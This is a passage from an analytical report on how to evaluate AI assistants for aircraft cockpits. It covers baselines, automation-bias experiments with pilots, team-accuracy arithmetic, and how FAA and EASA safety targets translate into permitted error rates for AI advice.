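A single pilot is the right comparison for most light aircraft. Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment by Beringer and Harris in which general aviation pilots flew a simulated Piper Malibu. When the autopilot drove the pitch trim steadily upward, only three of 25 pilots gave the best response, which was to hold down the disconnect switch and then pull the circuit breaker. On average, pilots took 10 seconds to act and another 35 to pull the breaker, though one needed almost 110. This result comes from one unusual fault in a 1997 experiment, so it does not establish a general error rate for single pilots.

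The proper baseline for an AI assistant in a modern airliner is a crew that already has an electronic checklist. Comparing the assistant with pilots working from memory would credit it with improvements that ordinary checklists already provide. In Hamman's 1997 simulator study, crews with a short printed checklist left out fewer steps and made fewer wrong or misordered actions than crews relying on memory, but they took longer. An electronic checklist should prevent more of these errors, at least for faults that trigger an alert.

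Crews also differ in ways that the average doesn't show. Investigators found that the captain of TransAsia 235 had struggled to handle engine failures in training. An assistant might help such a pilot a great deal but only distract an expert, and the average across all crews would then show just a small gain.

The best crews' performance is too strict a standard for approving an assistant, since most working pilots would also fail to meet it. But it shows what was possible, so if strong crews regularly solve an emergency from the information in the cockpit, missing data does not excuse an assistant's failure on it. Strict scoring can be unfair to strong crews, however, as it would have been to the crew of Southwest Flight 1380. Burian and colleagues describe the crew of a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in 1988. In the 13 minutes before landing, the crew completed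 all or much of 17 checklists, mostly from memory, and one pilot recalled opening the checklists only twice.

The fairest baseline is the crew that would otherwise fly the same aircraft with its existing equipment. The same assistant could meet this standard in a light aircraft and fail it in an airliner.

### Is better than average good enough?

Developers may argue that an assistant does not have to be perfect, only better than the average crew. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

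1. Average crews make serious errors in a known share of emergencies.
2. The assistant makes fewer serious errors in the same emergencies.
3. Its errors do no more harm than the crews' errors.
4. Crews with the assistant will therefore make fewer serious errors than crews without it.
5. Regulators should allow equipment that reduces serious errors.

The argument has force because nobody requires pilots to be perfect, and people could die if regulators kept out an assistant that would have prevented a crash like Kegworth. But the crew error rate is mostly unknown, as the evidence above shows, and an assistant that makes fewer errors on average could still make mistakes that are at least as harmful.

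Even when both error rates are known, an assistant that is more accurate than a crew cannot be assumed to improve the crew's performance. Suppose a crew alone would be wrong in 10 of 100 emergencies and the assistant in five, and all five of the assistant's errors occur in emergencies the crew would also get wrong. With the assistant, the crew would be wrong five times if it always chose the better answer, but 10 times, as often as it would be alone, if it always chose the worse one.

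If the assistant's five errors fall on emergencies that the crew would have handled correctly, the range is wider. The ideal crew would make no errors at all, because one of the two answers would always be right. The worst crew would make 15, half again as many as without the assistant. In general, if C is the number of emergencies the crew would get wrong, A the number the assistant gets wrong and B the number both get wrong, the total lies between

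B and C + A − B.

This leaves out any new mistakes that distraction or delay causes. An assistant that fails on different emergencies from the crew could therefore do the most good or the most harm, depending on how well pilots can tell a good answer from a bad one. Testing the assistant's accuracy without pilots would not show which.

An assistant can also make the same error on every aircraft that carries it. If there are 25 equally common kinds of emergency, and an assistant always misdiagnoses one but gets the rest right, its error rate is 4%. Crews might have an error rate of 10%, spread evenly across all 25 kinds. If a faulty batch of sensors then makes the kind the assistant misdiagnoses account for half of all emergencies, the assistant's error rate rises to 50%, while the crews' rate stays at 10%.

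Different crews make the same errors too, because they learn from the same handbooks and simulators. In 22 of the jet events that Sallee and Gibbons studied, crews reacted to one or two striking cues, such as a loud bang, and overlooked the rest. A developer can correct a software error on every aircraft with one update, whereas warnings to pilots often lose their effect. Sallee and Gibbons note that incidents of a given kind tend to fall after a safety campaign and then return to about their earlier rate. But someone has to find a software error before a developer can correct it, and an assistant used across a fleet could repeat a rare error many times before then.

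The better-than-average argument works only if evaluators compare crews with the assistant to similar crews without it. They must also use a realistic mix of emergencies and check what happens when that mix changes. The result then reflects how often crews accept wrong advice.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

If an assistant has some other benefit, such as saving time, its developer may only need to show that crews do not perform meaningfully worse with it, rather than that it reduces errors. Medical researchers use this approach, called a non-inferiority test, to compare a new treatment with an established one. Before the test, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept.

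A cockpit assistant could be judged by the rate of serious errors with it minus the rate without it. It passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that difference is below the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, and crews make serious errors in 10 of 100 runs without the assistant and 9 of 100 with it. The assistant fails because the interval runs from about 9 points better to 7 points worse. With the same rates in 2,000 runs per group, the interval would run from about 3 points better to 1 point worse, and the assistant would pass.

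A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that crews perform as well with an assistant as without one, because a small test can miss even a large drop in performance. Developers also need to compare crews using each new version with unaided crews, rather than with crews using the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each lower crew performance by 2 points could all pass, leaving crews 10 points worse off.

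The margin should apply separately to each class of emergency. Suppose 90 of every 100 emergencies are familiar and 10 are unusual, and that crews alone make serious errors in 5% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unusual ones. Suppose also that with an assistant, the rate falls to 2% in familiar emergencies but rises to 55% in unusual ones. The assistant would pass a test based on the average, because the overall rate falls from 8.5% to 7.3%, but crews would do much worse in the unusual emergencies, where they already had the most trouble.

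Before they see any results, examiners have to define the classes, for example by the type of failure, the time available and whether a checklist exists. If they define too many, each will contain too few runs to give a useful result. They also need to set stricter margins where an error is more likely to be fatal. A loss of 2 points might be acceptable for a cabin-temperature fault if the assistant saves the crew time, but it would be hard to justify for deciding which engine to shut down.

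## How crews perform with an AI assistant

An assistant's accuracy does not determine how well a crew performs with it. The result also depends on how often the crew succeeds when the advice is right, and how often it still succeeds when the advice is wrong. If p is the chance that the assistant is right, g the crew's success rate with good advice and f its success rate with faulty advice, then

team accuracy = p × g + (1 − p) × f.

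Assume, for illustration, that crews succeed 98% of the time with good advice and 40% of the time with faulty advice. An assistant that is right 86.5% of the time, the retrieval score reported for V-CoP, gives

0.865 × 0.98 + 0.135 × 0.40 ≈ 90%.

A crew that already succeeds 90% of the time alone would gain nothing from an assistant that is no more accurate than the crew. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the team would succeed about 95% of the time, halving the crew's failure rate.

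If c is the crew's success rate alone, the assistant helps only when p is greater than (c − f) ÷ (g − f). With the same assumptions, it must be right 86% of the time to help a crew that succeeds 90% of the time alone, and 95% of the time to help one that succeeds 95% of the time. It could not help a crew that succeeds 99% of the time, because even with perfect advice the success rate would be only 98%. Crews sometimes fail despite good advice because they make slips or reject it, as the captain of TransAsia 235 did when the warning display identified the correct engine.

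Developers can also improve crew performance by making the assistant's errors easier to catch. If crews recovered from faulty advice 70% of the time instead of 40%, they would need an assistant that was right only 71% of the time to match the 90% crew.

The 40% is harmful only if the crew would have done better in the same emergencies without advice, so the overlap between the crew's errors and the assistant's matters here too.

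Crews may also check an assistant less as it improves. Suppose its accuracy rises from 86.5% to 90%, but crews come to trust it so much that they recover from only 10% of its errors. Team accuracy then falls from 90.2% to 89.2%. Developers therefore cannot assume that g and f measured with one version of an assistant will stay the same for the next.

### Automation bias in a monitoring task

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of aircraft with electronic displays, call them omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

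*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives enough figures to fill in the formula. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

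| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 94% | 82% |
| Aid silent or wrong (12) | 47% | 99% |
| All (100) | 89% | 84% |

The middle row comes from subtracting the 88 events from the totals. The aid improved the overall score by five points but roughly halved the score on the events it got wrong. At these rates, an aid that was right on fewer than about 80% of events would have lowered the students' overall score, assuming they trusted it just as much.

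Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They did this even though they guessed, on average, that only 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were. Their general doubt about the system evidently did not make them check each message, though students who suspected more wrong instructions made fewer errors.

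The students had no aviation training and were in no danger. They also handled more than one event a minute, while a pilot may go years without an emergency. The figures therefore illustrate how g and f can be measured, but they are poor estimates of their values in a cockpit.

### Experiments with pilots

Experienced pilots also follow faulty aids. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Pilots learn to take fire warnings seriously, so their response was not necessarily careless. They could respond the same way to an advisory assistant if they had learned to take its advice as seriously.

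*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) examined how a bad recommendation affects a decision. Thirty airline pilots, in three groups, used a computer to plan routes around storms. The first group sketched its own routes, and the computer calculated fuel and times. The second could also ask the computer for a route that met set limits on turbulence and precipitation. The third had both tools and also received a recommended route automatically.

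In the hardest case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms. That route was chosen by one of the ten pilots who could only sketch their own routes, three of the ten who could request a suggestion, and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

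Nine of the ten pilots who received the computer's recommendation worked out alternatives in more than one direction, so they did not accept it blindly. Several rejected the western route because of turbulence late in the flight, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In an easier case, pilots who sketched one leg at a time had to zoom in on the map and saw how close the storm was, while pilots who judged a finished route on a national map often did not see this.

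The computer still helped when its suggestion was good. In another case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots who had more help from the computer, 19 went north.

The form of the advice also affects how pilots perform. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing the condition, and nine had a command display showing what to do. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than the pilots without an aid, especially when it came as a command or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

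A checklist is a set of commands, so an assistant that retrieves procedures cannot entirely avoid giving commands. It could show the evidence for its diagnosis first, such as "left engine vibration high, right engine normal", and then the checklist. The crew could compare this evidence with the instruments before moving a lever.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested ways of helping pilots choose a diversion airport. Support centered on recommendations increased overreliance and kept pilots from thinking beyond the system's limits. Continuous support worked better because it helped pilots develop their own ideas as the flight went on, but they tended to stop reasoning this way when a normal flight turned abnormal. Recommendations were useful when they confirmed or challenged an option the pilot already favored. If there is time, an assistant might therefore do better to ask for the crew's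 choice before giving its own.

### LISA: short warnings against a chatbot

*A Pilot Study* (2025), by an MIT-led group, is the most direct test of a language model's advice to pilots. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to one of two assistants. The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, which used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draw on the aircraft's manuals, runway information and instructional videos. Pilots could question it by voice or text, but did not have to use it. The other group had LISA, which read live data from the simulator and gave short spoken and written warnings without being asked. LISA combined fixed rules with machine learning and drew on reports of past accidents and near-accidents.

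Each pilot flew a single-engine Beech G36 alone from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The researchers loaded the aircraft to its maximum takeoff weight and set the temperature to 39°C, so it could barely climb. They also set a wind that favored runway 09, which leads into a box canyon, although runway 27 was safer.

In scenario 1, the engine had partly failed before takeoff. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed if they abandoned the takeoff. The researchers then told them the answer and began scenario 2 with a fully working engine. The pilots had to choose the safer runway, find in a 419-page handbook that the flaps should be up, and climb to 14,500 feet without stalling. They had two attempts.

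| Scenario | Success with the language model | Success with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| 1: abandon the takeoff | 0% | 80% |
| 2: climb to 14,500 feet | 36% | 100% |

Eleven pilots had the language model. The 80% can't be a share of all 12 remaining pilots, probably because the results leave out those who declined to fly in such conditions. Even with groups of about ten, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the rates are imprecise. With no successes in 11 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 28%.

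Nine of the 11 control pilots did not consult the language model in scenario 2. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration and lost trust after scenario 1, and many pilots found the model too wordy. The two pilots who did consult it asked about flaps. Its answer was to extend them slightly, which helps most training aircraft take off but is wrong for the G36 in those conditions. Both pilots crashed. Yuan and colleagues later found the same kind of error in newer models, whose answers followed general flying knowledge instead of the manual.

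Arnold and colleagues conclude that the model's answers led directly to the two crashes. The answers certainly made things worse, since they reassured pilots who had doubts. But most of the pilots already held the same wrong belief about flaps, so these two might have crashed anyway. Neither of them recovered on a second attempt. Of the nine pilots in the control group who did not consult the model, five crashed and four succeeded. This is the experiment's closest approximation to a result for unaided pilots, but those nine had chosen not to use the assistant and had already flown one scenario with it available.

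The experiment had no proper unaided group, so it cannot show whether the language model made pilots perform worse than they would have alone. The researchers omitted one partly so that participants would not know which system was new. The results also cannot show why LISA did better, because it differed from the control system in several ways. LISA spoke unprompted, kept its messages short and monitored the engine, while the control pilots had to think of a question. In scenario 1, a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask anything.

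The test favored LISA in other ways. LISA's developers ran the study, modeled the scenarios on real accidents and built LISA from accident reports. Its messages covered the runway, flaps and airspeed, the points on which the pilots were likely to fail. The study used a desktop simulator at one airport, so it cannot show how LISA would perform elsewhere. Neither scenario was a normal flight, so the study did not test whether LISA would give false alarms on one. The fixed order of the scenarios also mattered, though the researchers thought it did not, because the pilots' experience in scenario 1 apparently led most of the control group to abandon their assistant.

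False alarms could reduce LISA's advantage in regular use. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an experiment in which student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms. The students also performed better on the flying task, perhaps because they paid less attention to the alerts.

### AdaptiveCoPilot and an automated checklist

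*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a well-timed prompt does not always help on a routine task, though LISA's results might suggest otherwise. Eight pilots worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Sensors under the headset measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software used this to estimate the pilot's mental load. Based on the estimate, a small language model chose between text, speech and a virtual hand that pointed at the next control. Each pilot also worked with randomly chosen prompts, and with only the checklist and an audible alert for errors.

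The pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suspect that pilots became complacent with the guidance and concentrated less. Pilots liked the guidance, and it brought their working memory load closer to the level that the software classed as optimal. Wen and colleagues write in the abstract that the system reduced completion times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

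The study tested eight pilots on a preflight check, so it provides little evidence about emergencies, and only one of the pilots flew Black Hawks. Still, mental load and satisfaction both looked better in the condition with more errors, which is a reason not to judge an assistant by how comfortable it makes pilots feel.

Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, asked four professional pilots to evaluate a system that carries out an engine shutdown checklist when the second pilot is incapacitated. The system acts rather than only advising, but it counts down before each action so that the pilot can stop it. The pilots thought switching off an engine was too significant to leave to the system alone. They also disliked its spoken commentary, which could mask other sounds and delay urgent tasks. The pilots who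 used LISA, by contrast, mostly liked its spoken warnings, which were brief and did not narrate every step.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have run far more experiments on human-AI teams outside aviation than within it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g, unrelated to the g above). But they did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a crew does when selecting a checklist.

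Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In the same researchers' experiment with bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can better judge when to trust the AI. A skilled crew might therefore benefit even from a less accurate assistant, if the crew can recognize the assistant's mistakes.

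The same researchers have since tested whether newer AI changes these findings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Software agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35.

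While a pilot must remain in charge, the more relevant test is to compare crews with and without an assistant, and both averages are encouraging on that comparison. But they do not predict what would happen in a cockpit, because results varied greatly between experiments. People using an assistant also did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, which means they often rejected good advice, accepted bad advice or both. A more accurate model would not by itself correct that.

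### Are errors harmless because the pilot decides?

Developers sometimes present the pilot's final authority as a safeguard, because the mistakes of an assistant that only advises have no effect until a pilot acts on them. They argue that pilots, who are trained to check what they are told, will reject bad advice and lose only a little time.

This assumes that f, the formula's success rate with faulty advice, is about as high as the crew's success rate without advice in the same emergencies. The experiments above mostly contradict that assumption. The success rate of Skitka's students fell from 99% to 47% on the events the aid got wrong, although they had accurate gauges. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worse with inaccurate information than pilots with no aid.

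The argument has some support. In Layton and colleagues' study, six of the ten pilots who automatically received a poor route rejected it, and in Arnold and colleagues' study, most of the control group stopped consulting a chatbot they found unhelpful. Pilots are most likely to catch an error when they have time, an independent source of information and a clear idea of what would prove the advice wrong. A crew that sees the title "engine fire" above a checklist for a hydraulic failure can reject it in a second.

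Those conditions are missing when a crew most needs help. The two pilots who asked about flaps could have looked up the answer, but a pilot who trusts the handbook search more than the assistant has little reason to use the assistant. On Air France 447, the crew's own displays were misleading. Wrong advice that agrees with a pilot's own mistake is especially hard to catch, because pilots usually judge advice by whether it sounds right.

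The pilot's authority to reject the assistant's instructions also offers no protection against omissions. The crew cannot reject a warning that never came or see at a glance that a checklist is missing a step. If they have stopped monitoring a system because the assistant usually does it, a missing warning can do as much damage as bad advice.

Leaving the final decision to pilots matters for who controls the flight and who answers for the result, and it is better than letting an assistant act without any chance of correction. But it does not justify treating errors in the assistant's advice as harmless. A developer who relies on pilots to catch those errors has to measure how often pilots catch them.

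### Explanations and stated confidence

An assistant might help crews catch errors by explaining its advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to performance, but in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The change may reflect better explanations from newer models, but the researchers caution that such comparisons do not establish cause, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

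A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, as with the cowl-flap errors in AeroCopilotBench. An explanation probably helps most if it points to something the crew can verify. They can check "The flaps should be up, handbook page 214" (a page number invented for this example) against the handbook, whereas "slight flap improves lift on takeoff" only makes the advice more persuasive.

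Stated confidence also made no significant difference in 2024. In a cockpit, it could help only if it was calibrated and crews acted differently when it was low. The assistant described earlier is right 86.5% of the time, and crews using it reach 90% accuracy. If it marked half of its wrong answers as doubtful, and crews then succeeded in 80% of those cases instead of 40%, team accuracy would rise by 2.7 points. If it also marked as doubtful ten right answers in every 100 answers it gave, and success in those cases dropped from 98% to 90%, the crew would lose 0.8 points. Team accuracy would then be about 92%.

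Confidence labels stop helping if the assistant marks almost everything as doubtful, since crews would soon ignore them. They also do not help if the crew has no other way to find the answer. A pilot cannot tell from a low confidence figure what to do next, so the assistant should also show which instrument reading or checklist condition would resolve the doubt.

### Training and skill loss

Telling people to be careful has limited effect. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared several possible remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not reduce errors. Neither did adding a second crew member, though that person also had multiplication problems to solve, and a real monitoring pilot would have a clearer duty to watch the instruments. Students told that they must verify every instruction did no better than students told that they could.

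Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no instruction. People can learn to question an instruction on the screen, but to notice a missing one they must constantly monitor everything else, which is the work the aid was meant to take over.

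Regular use of an AI assistant may weaken the skills that crews need to catch mistakes. In a study reported by Inside Science, Casner's team presented 16 pilots with simple failures, such as a faulty airspeed indicator. The pilots usually noticed that something was wrong but were poor at investigating it. The team recommends extra practice, in flight or in a simulator, to counter the erosion of these skills. Automation may not be the only cause, since Casner also says that pilots are not really taught how to troubleshoot.

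An accurate assistant could hide a decline in crews' own skills. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and over several years the share of its errors that crews recover from falls from 40% to 20%. Team accuracy falls by only one percentage point. But if the same crews' success rate without the assistant has fallen from 90% to 80%, they will fail twice as often as before when it is unavailable.

Simulator sessions could slow the decline if pilots handled some emergencies without the assistant and others in which it gave wrong advice or none. Instructors would have to vary the errors and mix them with correct advice. If the assistant were wrong in every session, pilots might learn to reject its advice automatically, even when it was right.

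## What error rate safety targets permit and how to show it

Comparing crews with and without an assistant shows whether the assistant helps. Regulators of large aircraft also limit how often equipment may cause harm, with stricter limits for more serious harm. They wrote these limits with systems such as hydraulics and flight controls in mind, and no regulator has converted them into an error rate for AI advice. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but some inputs are unknown, and showing that an assistant meets the resulting error rate can take thousands of tests.

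### Severity classes and probability targets

Certification starts with failure conditions, the effects of failures on an aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aircraft, sorts them into five classes by severity. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* uses the same classes, with the same probability limits for the three most severe.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
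|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (once in a billion hours) | A |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ (once in 10 million hours) | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000 hours) | C |
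| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The regulations require a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". The numerical limits come from the guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the catastrophic or hazardous limit, or twice the major one. The FAA made "hazardous" a separate class only in August 2024, with a rule change in the Federal Register (2024).

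The figure of one in a billion goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or one per billion hours. EASA describes the assumption of 100 as arbitrary. An assistant that added dozens of new catastrophic failure conditions would make that assumption harder to defend.

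A low calculated probability is not enough to satisfy the rule, which also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is weak evidence if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Wrong advice can fall into different severity classes. Bad advice about a cabin-temperature fault might be minor, while naming the wrong engine just after takeoff could be catastrophic. A developer therefore has to list the ways an assistant can go wrong and classify each by its effect. For illustration, the calculations below assume that wrong advice in an emergency is hazardous.

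### Why misleading advice is usually worse than none

In an FAA example, the software that predicts wind shear may be complex, but its failures fall into three types: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An AI assistant can fail in similar ways, by raising an alarm on a normal flight, giving wrong advice in an emergency or giving no advice.

Misleading advice will usually belong in a more severe class than no advice, because it can lead the crew to work on the wrong problem, while a crew with no advice still has the instruments and the handbook.

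Losing the assistant can still cause harm. The FAA treats the loss of a failure warning as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. A crew that does not know the assistant has stopped working may take the lack of warnings to mean that nothing is wrong.

If wrong advice is classified as hazardous and missing advice as major, missing advice may occur 100 times as often as wrong advice. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one emergency per 10,000 hours, an assistant could abstain in up to 10% of emergencies and stay within the limit for major failures. This gives developers a reason to make an assistant abstain when it is unsure.

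### Design assurance levels

The last column of the table gives the design assurance level (DAL). The higher the level, the more rigorously engineers must develop and check the system. Engineers can test every possible state of a simple device, but complex software has too many states for that, so they control mistakes through the development process. They write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

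EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts ED-12/DO-178 as one way to do this for software. A developer may use another method if it gives an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it. This does not settle which assurance levels regulators would open to a learned model.

A DAL describes how strict the software's development process was, not the software's error rate. Level A means that engineers applied the strictest process, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often the finished software goes wrong.

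### Deriving the permitted error rate

Suppose that wrong advice does harm only when an emergency occurs, the assistant gives wrong advice and the crew does not correct it. If E is the number of emergencies per flight hour, w the chance of wrong advice in an emergency, m the chance that the crew misses the error and T the target, then

E × w × m ≤ T, or w ≤ T ÷ (E × m).

For systems that protect an aircraft from events such as fires and gusts, the FAA similarly considers how often the event happens together with how often the protection fails.

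With one emergency per 10,000 hours, E is 10⁻⁴. For the hazardous target of 10⁻⁷, the permitted error rate is

10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%,

if crews miss one error in ten. If they miss six in ten, which matches the earlier assumption that crews succeed 40% of the time with faulty advice, the permitted rate falls to about 0.17%, or one emergency in 600. The targets in the next table come from the guidance. All the other inputs are illustrative.

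| Target | Crews miss 1 error in 10 | Crews miss 6 in 10 | Crews miss every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| Hazardous, 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% | 0.0017% | 0.001% |

The top row permits a 100% error rate because an assistant that is always wrong can meet the major target if emergencies are rare and crews catch most errors. A safety target limits harm but does not require the equipment to be useful, so developers also have to compare how crews perform with and without it.

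V-CoP retrieved the right procedure information 86.5% of the time in 2024. If the other 13.5% all led to wrong advice and crews missed 60% of those errors, there would be roughly 8 uncorrected errors per million flight hours. That is just under the limit for major failures but about 80 times the limit for hazardous ones.

The crew's chance of missing an error is the most doubtful input. Few people have measured it, and the FAA says that assessing the probability of crew errors in numbers is not currently feasible, so an assistant's developer could not simply enter 0.1 or 0.6 in a certification analysis. Instead, engineers may assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognize the problem and the response does not overload them. Otherwise, the engineers must change the task or the system. If the analysis gave the crew no credit for catching errors, the permitted error rate for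 the hazardous target would be 0.1%. Full credit would remove the limit, but it would be hard to defend after the experiments in which pilots followed faulty advice.

### Using rates for particular emergencies

The limits depend just as much on the overall emergency rate. If crews faced an emergency every 1,000 hours, every limit in the table would be ten times stricter. The rate is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on which events count as emergencies. Pilots may use a checklist for a burned-out light as well as for an engine fire.

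For some events the FAA publishes rates that engineers may use without further justification. A fire in a cargo compartment, for example, has a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one in 29 million hours. Suppose wrong advice about such a fire would be catastrophic and crews would miss six errors in ten. The assistant could then be wrong in

10⁻⁹ ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.6) ≈ 4.8%

of these fires. Because the fire is so rare, even a frequent error produces few accidents.

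Relying on that result would be unwise. The FAA generally does not accept a design in which one failure, combined with an operational or environmental condition, leads to a catastrophe. Crews also have the least experience with rare emergencies and need good advice most when one occurs.

Multiplying the assistant's average error rate by the average chance that crews miss an error can underestimate the risk, because both may be higher in the same emergencies. Suppose that 90% of emergencies are common ones, in which the assistant is wrong 0.05% of the time and crews miss one error in ten. In the other 10%, it is wrong 1% of the time and crews miss six in ten. The assistant then causes about 6.5 uncorrected errors per 100 million hours, which is within the hazardous limit, and 93% of them occur in the unusual emergencies. Multiplying the averages would give only 2.2 errors per 100 million hours.

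Counting all wrong advice of the same severity against one allowance, as in the calculation here, is safer than treating each kind of emergency as a separate failure condition with its own allowance of 10⁻⁷. With 25 kinds, separate allowances would let the assistant cause 25 times as many errors in total and still meet the limit.

### Adding false alarms

An assistant that monitors the whole flight can also do harm when nothing is wrong. If F is the number of false alarms per hour and a is the chance that the crew responds with a harmful action, the condition becomes

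(E × w × m) + (F × a) ≤ T.

If there is one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the illustrative rate used earlier, and crews respond harmfully to one in 10,000 of them, the second term alone reaches the hazardous target, leaving no allowance for wrong advice in real emergencies. If the developer split the allowance evenly, the limits on wrong advice would halve, to 0.5% and about 0.08%, and crews could respond harmfully to no more than one false alarm in 20,000.

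Crews are unlikely to be that careful if the alarm looks serious. In the simulated flights described earlier, almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Losing one engine on an airliner with no other faults may count as major rather than hazardous, which would allow 100 times as many cases. But if crews always shut down an engine in response to a false alarm, the assistant could still raise only one false alarm per 100,000 hours.

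### Errors the crew would have made anyway

The formula attributes to the assistant every wrong outcome that follows wrong advice, including those in which the crew would have failed alone. If u is the chance that an unaided crew would fail in the same emergencies, the assistant adds only E × w × (m − u). With m at 60% and u at 10%, the limit on wrong advice rises from 0.17% of emergencies to 0.2%. If the emergencies are hard enough that unaided crews fail in 40% of them, the limit rises to 0.5%.

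The objection is stronger if we also count the benefits of good advice. Suppose unaided crews would fail in 10% of 10,000 emergencies, and an assistant gives wrong advice in 1% of them. Crews miss 60 of its 100 errors, but they would have failed in 10 of those 100 cases anyway, so the assistant adds 50 failures. In the other 9,900 emergencies, crews would have failed 990 times alone. If they fail 2% of the time with good advice, they fail 198 times, so the assistant prevents 792 failures and adds 50. Its 60 uncorrected errors are still six times the hazardous limit, so a strict reading would prohibit its use.

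That argument is serious, since crews alone exceed the limit by a factor of 100 on the same assumptions. However, the FAA's method sets a limit for each failure condition and does not subtract accidents the same equipment prevents. Its definition of a failure condition also includes effects that an error only contributed to. The method makes some sense, because a developer can easily overestimate the benefit of a new assistant, and the assistant's errors harm different passengers from the ones it saves.

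It is best to use the formula to limit new harm, and to test the assistant's overall effect by comparing crews with and without it. If the two results conflict, as in this example, a regulator has to decide how much new harm to accept in return for the benefit. The regulator would need u measured in the emergencies the assistant gets wrong, because a crew's average failure rate could be very different.

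### Can a software error have a probability?

All of this assumes that wrong advice has a rate, which many engineers would dispute for ordinary software. It makes sense to ask how often pumps fail because they wear out, but a mistake in software is there from the start and recurs whenever the same conditions return. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures, while recognizing that an error may cause a failure.

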